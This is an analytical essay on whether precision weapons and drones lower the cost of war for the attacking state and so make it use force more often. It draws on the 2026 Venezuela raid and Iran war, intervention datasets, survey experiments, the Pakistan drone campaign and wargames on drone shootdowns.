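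The US raid in Venezuela killed no Americans, though at least seven were wounded, including the pilot of a badly damaged helicopter. Garcia Cano, Madhani and Janetsky (2026), in *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation*, reported that the raid killed at least 24 Venezuelan security officers, while Cuba announced the deaths of 32 of its military and police officers. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Was Primed To Destroy Three Venezuelan Airfields*, put the total death toll between 75 and 100. At least two of the dead were civilians, according to Homestead and Kavanagh (2026), in *Budgetary Costs of U.S. Military Operations in Venezuela*.

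The planners had expected worse. On 23 December 2025, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had signed an opinion on whether the president could order the raid without Congress. He warned that "risks to the mission are significant" and that success would depend on surprise. He wrote that as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites might lie along the route and that the garrison might "go down fighting".

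The Office of Legal Counsel holds that a president may use force without Congress if doing so serves a national interest and if the expected nature, scope and duration of the operation fall short of war "in the constitutional sense". Expected casualties are part of that judgement. Gaiser thought it unlikely that even losing the entire strike force would amount to the sustained casualties of a constitutional war. He compared such a loss with 40,934 casualties in Vietnam, a figure that counts only the Americans killed in action there. If Vietnam is the standard, almost any raid falls short of war, however dangerous it is for the people who carry it out.

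Gaiser said the hardest part of his analysis was whether the raid could lead to a war. If Venezuela had shot down the helicopters, the president might have felt bound to respond. But WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reports that officials had assured the lawyers they had no plan for a sustained operation after heavy American losses, or for occupying the country if unrest followed. Gaiser took this as a reason to expect no war. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* objects that this reasoning rewards officials for not planning. In 2018, by contrast, the same office had treated the military's plans for limiting casualties and escalation in Syria as a point in favour of the strikes there.

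Earlier, safer operations had helped to make this one legally possible. Maurer (2026) shows in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* that Gaiser based the president's authority on the office's opinions about air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018, without discussing the text of the Constitution or court decisions. Just Security adds that the office had approved the Libyan bombing partly because no ground invasion would follow, and a 1994 deployment to Haiti partly because no bombing would come first. Gaiser used both as precedents for an operation that combined bombing with ground troops. Legal approval for force that risks few soldiers can therefore be used later to justify force that risks many.

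The raid is weak evidence that governments use force only when it is safe for their own side, because it went ahead despite a serious chance of losing troops. Surprise, electronic warfare and strikes on air defences reduced that risk, but nobody can know whether Trump would have ordered the raid without them.

Neither the public nor Congress had much chance to object before the raid to capture Maduro. Newsday reports that Republican leaders said they had no advance notice. In a weekend poll taken after the raid was over, roughly four in ten Americans approved of sending the military to capture him, about as many opposed it, and two in ten were unsure. The operation therefore lacked majority support even though it succeeded and no Americans died.

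### Costs other than soldiers' deaths

If fewer soldiers die, restraint has to come from something else. Concern about civilian deaths is one possible source, and it does seem to affect how governments use force. Gaiser wrote that three Venezuelan airfields also used by civilians would, for that reason, be struck only if fighters gathered there to intercept the assault force. The planners also chose a time when many Venezuelan soldiers would be on leave. Concern about civilian deaths did not stop the boat strikes, which continued for months after legal experts widely condemned them as unlawful killings.

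Allies objected to American policy but had little visible effect on it. Soon after the raid, Trump renewed his demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and did not rule out attacking Colombia. The leaders of France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Britain publicly backed Denmark. American ships stayed in the region and kept blockading Venezuela's oil tankers. Allied support can also make force easier to use. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration cited its supporting role in NATO as a reason it did not need Congress's approval.

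Money does little to restrain small operations. Homestead and Kavanagh estimate that the operations around Venezuela cost at least $4.7 billion between August 2025 and March 2026, less than half a percent of a trillion-dollar annual defence budget. A boat strike used munitions worth between $268,000 and $1 million. The Iran war cost far more, $37.5 billion by 21 July according to an estimate by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reported in WPLG's *The Latest* (2026). The administration asked Congress for another $87.6 billion, mostly to replenish the Pentagon. Such a request gives Congress more leverage than it has when it tries to end a war, because legislators can withhold new money by doing nothing, while a law to stop the fighting needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

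The Iran war is the best recent test of restraints that do not depend on heavy losses. It began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, and Trump initially expected it to last four to six weeks. Frank (2026), in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*, reports that by late October the Pentagon had counted 23 American deaths, 11 of them from enemy fire, and 865 wounded. Those losses were small for a war of that length, but the American public still turned against it. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and American petrol prices rose. Iran had found a way to impose a cost on American citizens without killing many American soldiers, and Kant's second burden, paying for the war, reached voters directly.

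Several Republicans changed their position, though seldom in ways that constrained the president. On 3 June the House voted 215–208 for a resolution to end the fighting. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the Senate adopted it later that month, the first time during this war that both chambers had passed such a measure. It was a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president for signature, and since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling most lawyers have thought that such a resolution cannot bind him. The administration called it "poorly timed and meaningless" and did not change its policy.

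A binding version would face a veto. Trump vetoed the two war powers resolutions that Congress passed in his first term, on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, and Congress has never overridden a veto of such a resolution. Another attempt to pass one, on Iran, failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50 on 24 September. ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Jon Husted, who was in a close race for re-election, said that week that the war had to end quickly to bring down petrol prices, but then voted against the resolution.

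Congress has used its control of funding to stop a bombing campaign in which few Americans died. In 1973, after the last American combat troops had left Vietnam, Nixon continued to bomb Cambodia. Congress refused to fund the bombing beyond 15 August, and it ended that day. The Watergate scandal had weakened Nixon, and legislators had just lived through a war that killed more than 58,000 Americans. A president with a loyal majority in Congress and no recent war of that kind would be much harder to stop this way.

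## Did precision air power make the United States fight more often?

American law and public opinion did little to stop the campaigns in Libya and the Caribbean, where few Americans were in danger. If safer weapons make governments more willing to fight, the effect should appear in the American record, because the United States has used guided weapons on a larger scale than any other state. But these weapons came into wide use just as the Soviet Union collapsed, which also made intervention safer for Americans.

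### Fewer flights, from farther away

An unguided bomb lands where speed, height and wind carry it. Crews therefore had to fly low, drop many bombs and come back often, and each flight gave the defenders another chance to shoot. A guided bomb steers itself towards a spot of laser light or, since the late 1990s, towards satellite coordinates, and crews can release it from beyond the reach of guns and small missiles. American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam and lost 11 aircraft without putting it out of use for long. In 1972 two raids, mostly with laser-guided bombs, wrecked it.

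Precision air power almost eliminated NATO's own deaths in the Kosovo war. On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from attacking Albanian civilians in Kosovo. That evening President Clinton said he did not intend to send troops to fight there. The 78-day campaign involved about 38,000 sorties, some 10,500 of them strikes. Guided weapons made up roughly a third of the bombs and missiles, compared with under a tenth in the 1991 Gulf War. For much of the campaign pilots stayed above 15,000 feet, too high for shoulder-fired missiles to reach. Yugoslav air defences shot down two American aircraft, and rescuers recovered both pilots. No allied service member died in combat, though two American helicopter pilots died in a training crash in Albania.

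The bombing killed between 489 and 528 civilians according to Human Rights Watch, and at least 1,200 according to the Yugoslav government. In April pilots mistook a column of refugees near Djakovica for a military convoy and killed about 70 people. In May satellite-guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They landed where they were aimed, but planners had chosen the wrong building. Serbian forces meanwhile drove some 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo, and aircraft at that height could do little to stop them.

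Clinton ruled out a ground war in Kosovo, the option most likely to kill Americans, when he began the bombing. This fits the theory that leaders use force more readily when it risks fewer of their own troops. But he also remembered Bosnia, where NATO did not begin sustained bombing until after the massacre of some 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. Kosovo was less typical than its fame suggests. *A Wiki-based Dataset of Military Operations with Novel Strategic Technologies (MONSTr)* (Gannon and Chávez, 2023) covers more than 300 American operations from 1989 to January 2021. About half involved ground troops, 43% involved aerial bombing and 9% involved drones, though the dataset excludes CIA drone strikes.

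### Counting interventions

The largest count of American interventions, from the Military Intervention Project at Tufts University, is almost 400 since 1776, about half of them between 1950 and 2019 (Kushi and Toft 2023, *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*). Tufts Now (2023) gives the total as 393, with 114 after 1989 and 72 since 2000. Toft and Kushi's book *Dying by the Sword*, as quoted in a review by Warwick Powell, gives averages of 2.4 interventions a year from 1946 to 1989 and 3.7 from 1990 to 2019, an increase of about half.

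The timing of this increase does not fit the spread of guided weapons well. The data end in 2019, so the Tufts figures imply 42 interventions in the 1990s, or 4.2 a year, and only 3.6 a year over the next two decades. Meanwhile, guided weapons became more common, reaching about two-thirds of the bombs and missiles used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If they had caused the increase, the rate should have kept rising. However, the project counts interventions and not the amount of force in each, so a president could order many more strikes within a long war without adding to the total.

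The type of intervention also changed. For most of American history, displays of force, such as sending an aircraft carrier to a tense region, outnumbered uses of force. Toft told Tufts Now that the reverse has been true in recent years. One would expect this shift if lower risk to American forces had led the United States to replace threats with strikes. It could also reflect a change of opponents, since a carrier offshore may intimidate a government more than a terrorist group.

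Other scholars question what the project counts. Gannon and Chávez count only actions by combat forces against a foreign adversary over a political issue. They found 65 separate American interventions in all the post-1989 datasets combined, compared with the project's 114. In their *Supplemental Appendix for A Wiki-based Dataset of Military Operations*, they note that Kushi and Toft also include threats, training exercises, evacuations and disaster relief. Gannon and Chávez rejected 24 of the 33 cases that the project records as naval, including one called "Fishing Boats" and a mission to help Venezuelan refugees.

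The project has revised its totals substantially. An earlier web page, the Center for Strategic Studies' *MIP Research*, gave over 500 interventions, more than a third of them after 1999. The later figures put only 18% of 393 interventions in that period, which cuts the number of recent cases by more than half. But Kushi regards the count since 2001 as too low because the government hides some operations, according to Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022). Because the researchers applied the same definition to the Cold War and the years after it, the increase is more believable than either total, but its size remains uncertain.

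### The end of the Soviet Union

Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, attribute the increase instead to the change in the balance of power after the Cold War, which left the United States without an equal. Using statistical models that allow for the influence of earlier interventions, they found that interventions were significantly more frequent after 1990 than during the Cold War. But this is another before-and-after comparison, and guided weapons had their first great public success in the 1991 war against Iraq, just as the second period began, so it cannot easily separate the effects of the two changes.

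The diplomacy of that war supports their reading. Moscow had long been Iraq's main arms supplier, yet in November 1990 it voted for the UN resolution that authorised the attack. Earlier presidents had to consider whether bombing a Soviet client might bring in the Soviet Union. In the bargaining model this danger is part of the sender's cost of war, so removing it would have the same effect as a safer weapon. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) notes that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended, although most theorists had expected a world with one superpower to be peaceful.

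Kushi and Toft find this puzzling because a country without a strong rival has fewer vital interests to defend and ought to intervene less. It is less puzzling if the expected losses from using force fell faster than the stakes. A state that expects to lose little by fighting will fight over smaller stakes, which is consistent with Toft's complaint that the United States now pursues "fewer and lower national interests". This argument holds for either cause of the lower losses.

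The Soviet collapse explains the increase in American interventions in the 1990s better than guided weapons do. The increase came early in the decade, and the interventions in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia all put American troops on the ground. Guided weapons may have had more effect on how presidents intervened than on how often. In his essays on American force, the political scientist Richard Betts argues that the quick victory over Iraq misled presidents of both parties into pursuing ambitious aims with limited force, frequently and often hesitantly. In his account, the belief that war would now bring few American casualties mattered even where it was wrong.

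### Having the weapons and paying for them

In a 1993 debate about intervening in Bosnia, Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, asked the sceptical General Colin Powell, the country's top military officer, what was the point of having a "superb military that you're always talking about if we can't use it" (Defense Priorities, *Grand Strategy*, 2025). Albright was assuming that having a capable force is a reason to use it. It is hard to test whether having such a force makes a government more likely to fight, because a government that already expects to fight may build up its forces first.

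Fordham (2004), in *A Very Sharp Sword*, tried to determine whether greater military capabilities lead the United States to use force or whether it builds them because it expects to fight. He found that greater capabilities did make the United States use force more often. Past uses of force influenced what it built, but he found little evidence that leaders could foresee their current needs, which makes expected wars a weaker explanation for the weapons. He also found that spending had become less closely tied to the use of force as the military moved towards fewer, more expensive weapons and better-paid personnel. Precision forces fit this pattern, so extra spending on them may increase the frequency of force less than extra spending once did. Fordham studied how much force a president has available, so his result is little evidence about whether presidents use it more when fewer Americans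 would die.

In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that democracies with unequal incomes tend to build armed forces that rely more on machines than on soldiers. A volunteer army spares most voters from fighting, and richer people pay most of the tax that buys the machines. If a campaign costs $100 per household on average but the typical household pays only $40, that household gains if it values the campaign at more than $40, even if the campaign is worth less than it costs the country. Caverley therefore thinks voters who back such wars are not being fooled. He uses the same reasoning to explain why President Johnson relied on firepower in Vietnam, although fighting insurgents called for more infantry among the population.

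The Iran war of 2026 is consistent with part of this argument, because Americans turned against it when it raised the price of their petrol. The smaller campaigns fit the argument less well. The raid on Caracas lacked majority support, and the bombing of Somalia receives almost no American news coverage. Voters can hardly have demanded a campaign that most of them have not heard of. The use of force that risks few American lives may depend more on voters' indifference than on their support.

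Counts of the dead also understate the burden of war on the sender. Tanisha Fazal showed in *Dead Wrong?* (2014) that better medicine, faster evacuation and body armour have turned many deaths into injuries. Armies used to have about three wounded for every soldier killed, while the American ratio in recent wars has been closer to ten. Scholars who measure war by battle deaths may therefore mistake better survival for a decline in war. By late October the ratio in the Iran war was almost 38 to one, though the wounded now include many concussions that earlier armies would not have recorded. The government pays to treat injured veterans for decades, long after voters have judged the war, so some of the fall in the sender's burden is only a fall in the part that people notice.

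### The jump in 2025

President Trump's second term allows a sharper comparison, because the number of strikes changed suddenly and the weapons did not. The conflict monitor ACLED counted 573 American air and drone strikes between 20 January 2025 and 5 January 2026, or 658 including those carried out with partners, compared with 494 and 694 over President Biden's four years. Other releases of its data give different totals. The Brussels Times' *Almost as many US air strikes in one year of Trump* (2026) gives 587 and 672 for the full first year of Trump's second term, and Military Times reported at least 626 strikes, against 555 under Biden. On all of these counts, the yearly rate under Trump was roughly four to five times Biden's average.

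Most of the increase came from Trump's bombing of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, from 15 March until a ceasefire on 6 May. According to The Brussels Times, about 70% of the strikes hit Yemen and 20% hit Somalia. Some 200 strikes hit countries other than Yemen, not far above Biden's average of 174 a year across all countries.

Biden had also bombed the Houthis, from January 2024, with cruise missiles and carrier aircraft like those Trump used. Because the two presidents had nearly the same arsenal, the risk to Americans alone does not explain why they struck at different rates. The rules for strikes had also changed. DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) links the escalation there to Trump's decision to lift restrictions on drone strikes and raids outside declared combat zones. Biden's rules had generally required the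 president's approval for such operations. The new rules let commanders decide and widened the range of people they could attack.

The low risk to Americans therefore cannot have caused the jump, but it may have permitted it. Trump said at his inauguration that he would be judged partly by the wars he stayed out of. Within a year he had struck seven countries, according to The Washington Post's *Here's where Trump has ordered U.S. military strikes in his second term* (2026), mostly from aircraft and ships. The strikes on Nigeria used cruise missiles fired from a ship in the Gulf of Guinea. Having said that at his inauguration, he would probably not have sent ground troops to all seven. Money restrained him less, since the Yemen campaign cost more than $1 billion in its first month.

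If low risk allows presidents to use force without pushing them to, it should make them differ more in how often they use it. A reluctant president can leave low-risk weapons unused, while a willing one can order hundreds of strikes before American losses draw public attention. The limits a government sets for itself then matter more, but a president can remove them with a signature.

Somalia fits this pattern. Trump had loosened similar rules in 2017, and the annual record before his second term was 63 strikes, in 2019. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports US Africa Command's figures of at least 124 strikes in 2025 and 104 by 1 December 2026. The 2025 total exceeded those of the Bush, Obama and Biden administrations combined. The true numbers may be higher, since Somali media have reported strikes that the command denies. The rules may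 not explain the whole increase, because Somali government forces have been in heavy ground fighting with the Islamist group al-Shabaab, which gives American commanders more targets regardless of who approves the strikes.

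## Do drones make states use force more often, and do the clashes stay small?

American strike counts cannot show the effect of drones alone, because presidents, rules and opponents changed while drones spread. Researchers can hold those factors fixed in an experiment by describing the same crisis to several groups, changing only the kind of force available, and comparing the answers.

### Support for starting an attack

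*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) used a mock news story about a US plan to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each respondent read one of three versions, in which drones, crewed aircraft dropping bombs, or paratroopers would carry out the attack, and then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. The respondents were 1,000 people chosen to represent American adults and another 1,202 recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

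Many people in every group supported the attack, and the type of attack changed their support only a little. In the representative sample, the odds of choosing the strongest level of support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. For example, if 50% of those who read about drones chose that level, about 42% of those who read about paratroopers would. Support for drone attacks was not significantly higher than support for attacks by crewed aircraft. Respondents expected more American casualties from paratroopers but thought the three kinds of attack were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians, so the safety of American troops probably explains why they preferred drones to paratroopers.

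The effect of drones on public support depended on the purpose of the attack. Another experiment varied whether the United States was pursuing terrorists, protecting shipping in the Persian Gulf, helping Yemen's government against rebels or intervening for humanitarian reasons. When terrorists were the target, using ground troops instead of drones lowered the likelihood that a respondent would agree with the attack by 10 percentage points or slightly less. For each of the other purposes, the drop was 15 to 20 points. But ground troops sent after terrorists still had more support than drones sent for any other reason. Drones therefore added the most support for the operations that people thought least important. If governments fight only when the goal is worth the expected losses, these are the operations where reducing losses should matter most. Roughly 20 to 40% of respondents still opposed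 using drones, depending on the purpose.

Walsh and Schulzke also tested the warning by Kaag and Kreps that drones create a moral hazard. Respondents read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Half learned that the defence secretary had found the decision easy because alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, were unlikely to work, and half that he had found it difficult because the alternatives were likely to work. Good alternatives reduced support for the plan by 10 to 20 points whatever the weapon. If drones made people careless about force, good alternatives should have reduced support for sending ground troops but not for sending drones.

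This is evidence against the idea that citizens stop asking whether a strike is necessary once it puts none of their soldiers at risk. But the respondents knew that a senior official thought other means would probably work, which citizens rarely know. The experiment also doesn't show whether leaders, who do know the alternatives, respond the same way.

### What officers would recommend

Military officers seem more sensitive to the choice of weapon than the public is. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 78 officers and staff at two American military colleges whether they would advise attacking a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. Every version of the question gave the enemy a 50% chance of attacking the American force and the mission a moderate chance of success. Of the 25 who read about special operations troops, 2 (8%) advised attacking,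 compared with 8 of 26 (31%) for a crewed bomber and 17 of 27 (63%) for a drone. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

The same question produced no such pattern among 303 members of the public. Support was 61% for ground troops, 52% for a bomber and 57% for a drone, and the differences were not statistically significant. Lin-Greenberg suspected that the question was unrealistic because ordinary citizens are not asked whether to launch a raid. He therefore asked another 1,609 Americans whether they approved of the government's plan, and varied the plan's chance of success.

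| Force used | Approve, low chance of success | Approve, high chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 40% | 77% |

Replacing ground troops with drones added about 24 points to approval, whether the chance of success was high or low. Raising the chance of success added at least 37 points for every kind of force. These results fit the finding by Gelpi and his colleagues that people care more about winning than about casualties, but also show that casualties matter separately.

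Drones had a clear advantage over crewed aircraft in public support here, unlike in Walsh and Schulzke's Yemen experiment. This may be because the militants in Yemen had no weapons that could reach an aircraft, whereas a hostile state might well shoot down a bomber. If so, drones add little public support for a dominant power's attacks on people who could not have hit its pilots anyway. They add more against an opponent with air defences, but such an opponent can also destroy today's slow drones more easily.

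Fewer experiments study leaders themselves. In a later article, Lin-Greenberg cites research by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider as showing that American presidents, too, are more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. His own dissertation includes a planning exercise in which seven teams, made up mostly of military personnel, had to choose an aircraft to photograph a suspected training camp near a hostile border. Six sent only a drone, and the seventh sent a drone and a crewed aircraft. The exercise shows that planners will replace crewed aircraft with drones, but because every team had to send something, it does not show that they would fly missions they would otherwise have cancelled.

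One real case in the dissertation may show drones leading to additional missions. In June 2017, Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone deep inside Pakistani airspace. The flight was one of several Iranian drone incursions that year. Iran had rarely violated Pakistani airspace before, although it had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have done so.

### Strikes in Pakistan

Pakistan was also the site of the best-documented US drone campaign. The CIA began arming drones in 2001 and made its first strike in Pakistan in June 2004, killing Nek Mohammed, a Taliban leader, along with two boys and several other people who may have been civilians. Strikes remained rare for the next few years, with two in 2006 and four in 2007. They then rose to about 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010, before falling to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, according to Walsh and Schulzke's figures.

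The sudden increase in strikes came seven years after the United States first had armed drones, so the weapon alone cannot explain it. Until 2008, American officials had to locate a particular militant leader before ordering a strike. Early that year the Bush administration also allowed "signature strikes" on groups of armed men who behaved like militants, as long as no civilians seemed to be near. Better intelligence and a larger fleet may have contributed, but the timing suggests that rules limited the number of strikes more than cost did. Strikes in Somalia also rose after Trump loosened similar rules.

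In May 2013 President Obama tightened the rules, announcing that drone strikes outside declared war zones would require "near certainty" that the target was the right person and that no civilians would be hurt. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. The earlier standard had been "reasonable certainty", which accepted some civilian deaths. Obama said at the end of his presidency that criticism from Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and others had encouraged him to increase oversight. Political pressure therefore restrained the campaign even though it put no American pilots at risk.

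Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tried to measure how much difference this made. Officials told them the new standard had taken effect around July 2011, almost two years before the announcement. The researchers used regression discontinuity, fitting trends to the monthly data before and after that date and looking for a sudden jump between them. They estimated that the standard prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike.

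Their data, which come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, give these averages:

| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes a month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| All deaths per strike | 8.6 | 6.1 |

Deaths per strike are total deaths divided by the number of strikes, using the midpoint between the Bureau's lowest and highest estimates. The estimate of 12 deaths a month is less certain than these averages. It fell just short of statistical significance on the researchers' most cautious test, and further short when they compared four years on each side of the date instead of 22 months.

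Raman and colleagues found no sudden drop in the number of strikes in July 2011. Strikes had peaked in 2010 and declined gradually. The rule seems to have made each strike less deadly for civilians without abruptly reducing how often the United States struck. Such a rule could even help a campaign continue by reducing the condemnation that might otherwise end it. A 2012 Pew poll found that 94% of Pakistanis thought American drones were killing too many civilians.

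Drone strikes also do harm beyond the deaths they cause directly. People living near the Afghan border told researchers that they avoided visiting one another's homes because they could not tell who might be a target. Militants may also respond with more violence. Walsh and Schulzke cite research in Iraq, where American forces' accidental killings of civilians led to more militant attacks in the areas where the government was weakest. They also describe the argument, similar to Gartzke's, that militants who cannot reach a drone's pilot will turn to terrorism against civilians. Their surveys of Americans could not test that prediction, since it concerns what the people under attack choose to do.

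### Drones in other countries' civil wars

The United States no longer dominates the use of armed drones. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) report in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that American strikes caused the great majority of drone deaths between 2009 and 2018, but only 16% in 2021. From 2018 to 2023, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, and the number of armed groups that launched a drone attack rose from six to 91.

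Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones encourage outside governments to join civil wars, because they are cheap to supply and don't put the supplier's own people at risk. In Sudan, Iran has given drones to the army, Egypt has sent it Turkish ones, and the United Arab Emirates has supplied Chinese models to the rival Rapid Support Forces, all despite a UN arms embargo. China would not send troops to Myanmar but did send drones to its military government. Each of these suppliers is much stronger than the forces it is helping, so they show on a regional scale how a dominant power might use force through others.

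They also compare two uprisings by the M23 rebels in eastern Congo. In 2012 and 2013 the rebels fought without air support and failed. In a later offensive, Rwandan drone strikes helped them capture the cities of Goma and Bukavu. The comparison suggests that drones made a difference, but other things also changed in the decade between the two uprisings.

The argument relies on examples of wars that involved drones, without a statistical comparison to wars that did not. Outside powers armed governments and rebels long before drones became common. Myanmar's military already had Russian fighter jets and Chinese missiles, so the drones may simply have added to an existing supply of foreign weapons. To show that drones caused an intervention, researchers would need evidence that the outside power would otherwise have stayed out or sent less.

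Schwartz and colleagues' account of how drones affect the fighting is better supported. Constant surveillance makes it hard to gather troops for a surprise attack, and large numbers of cheap drones can hit soldiers who leave cover. This can cause a long stalemate, as in Ukraine, which was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month. But drones can bring a quick victory when only one side has many of them and the other has poor air defences. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones to destroy about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

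The contrast also shows that drones do not always reduce a state's casualties. They protect the people who operate them from a distance, but in Ukraine both sides have used them to kill soldiers in the trenches. A state that expects to fight an opponent with many drones may therefore expect to lose more soldiers in a ground war than it would have before. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the Ethiopian government, which could buy cheap drones, became less willing to negotiate, and that thousands more civilians died.

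### When a drone is shot down

States can start more operations without causing more wars if the operations stay limited. When a small operation grows, it is often because the target shot down an aircraft and the sender retaliated. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied responses to such shootdowns using a wargame with 28 people who had military experience. He divided them into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior American commander.

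The scenario was a territorial dispute between two invented countries, Dakastan, an American ally, and Katunia. Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen on Katunia's side of the border. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three teams had the same scenario, except that the aircraft was crewed and its four crew members had died.

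None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams suggested diplomatic protests, a show of force, fighter escorts for later flights, or moving the flights farther from the border. Two of the crewed-aircraft teams wanted to hit Katunian military sites, and the third planned to attack any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies.

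The players' discussions suggest why losing a drone led to a weaker response than losing a crew. Players who lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." A colonel on a team that had lost a crew said "The gloves are off." But most of the reasoning was practical, and players were not indifferent to losing a drone. Every drone team worried that a strike would provoke Katunia, and three of the four worried that doing nothing would look weak. One team threatened to use force if Katunia shot down another aircraft.

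There were only seven games, but the split between them is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they had lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured, so the difference does not depend only on deaths.

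The games had no opposing team, so the players never had to deal with Katunia's reply. The players were also military planners, not elected leaders, who face voters. They considered only one shootdown, and Lin-Greenberg expects that a state that kept losing drones might respond more harshly, particularly if it had only a few.

### What states have done

Two incidents in 2015 closely resemble the wargame. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

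The American experience in the Cold War was similar. The United States usually refused to acknowledge losing drones over communist countries, even after its opponents publicly displayed the wreckage. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force. But Lin-Greenberg notes that in most cases the loss of a crewed aircraft led only to a strongly worded diplomatic message. Drones can prevent the rare serious crisis, but many of the incidents they replace would have stayed small anyway.

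Iran's destruction of an American drone in June 2019 is a less clear example of restraint. The drone cost about $130 million, but President Trump stressed that "We had nobody in the drone." He had first approved air strikes, then called them off shortly before they were due, saying they would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The absence of a pilot seems to have helped change Trump's mind, but it had not stopped him from approving the strikes.

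Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in his book *The Remote Revolution* that drones encourage governments to deploy military force, but that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than those with crewed aircraft. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he warns of a moral hazard, because leaders who see drones as less costly may get into more confrontations. The same article reports that Russia frequently flew drones into NATO countries in 2025, and that those countries usually tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

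A target that expects no retaliation for destroying a drone has more reason to shoot. In a review of the book, Amer Alnajar reports Lin-Greenberg's finding that officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening crewed Su-25 jet. Drones therefore get shot down more often, though each shootdown provokes a milder reaction.

A drone can also start a clash that draws in crewed aircraft. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and responded to the incursion by sending crewed jets to bomb the base that had launched it. Syrian air defences brought down one of the jets. Its crew survived, but according to Alnajar, Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in response.

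### Adding up the two effects

Alnajar's main objection is that Lin-Greenberg never estimates how drones affect total violence if they make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. The book's evidence is about single incidents, but its policy advice, including a suggestion to reconsider restrictions on drone exports, is about whole conflicts. Lin-Greenberg also concedes that drones narrow the range of settlements that rivals could accept instead of fighting. Alnajar thinks drones could lead to more low-level violence rather than less conflict.

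A simple calculation, in which most of the numbers are invented, illustrates what the answer depends on. Suppose a strong state faces 100 crises in which it could strike. It would strike in 31 of them if it used crewed aircraft and in 63 if it used drones, the percentages from Lin-Greenberg's survey of officers about the chemical weapons plant. Each strike kills five people on the ground. The target shoots down 4% of the crewed aircraft and 20% of the drones, the same fivefold ratio as in the survey about the Shahed and the Su-25. Half of the crewed losses lead to a larger clash. Nobody knows the equivalent share for drones, so the table shows results for three values.

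| Weapon | Chance that a shootdown leads to a larger clash | Larger clashes | Total deaths if each larger clash kills 200 | Total deaths if each kills 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 50% | 0.6 | 280 | 6,400 |
| Drones | 20% | 2.5 | 820 | 25,500 |
| Drones | 5% | 0.6 | 440 | 6,600 |
| Drones | 1% | 0.1 | 340 | 1,600 |

In this example, drones are shot down about ten times as often as crewed aircraft, because they fly twice as many missions and are five times as likely to be lost on each one. The chance of escalation after a shootdown must fall to a tenth of its level with crewed aircraft to keep the number of larger clashes the same. If each larger clash kills 200 people, drones lead to more deaths in every row. The 32 additional strikes kill 160 people, more than the roughly 124 who die in larger clashes when the state uses crewed aircraft. If larger clashes are very deadly,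 drones could lead to a quarter as many deaths or four times as many, depending on how often governments choose not to escalate after losing a drone.

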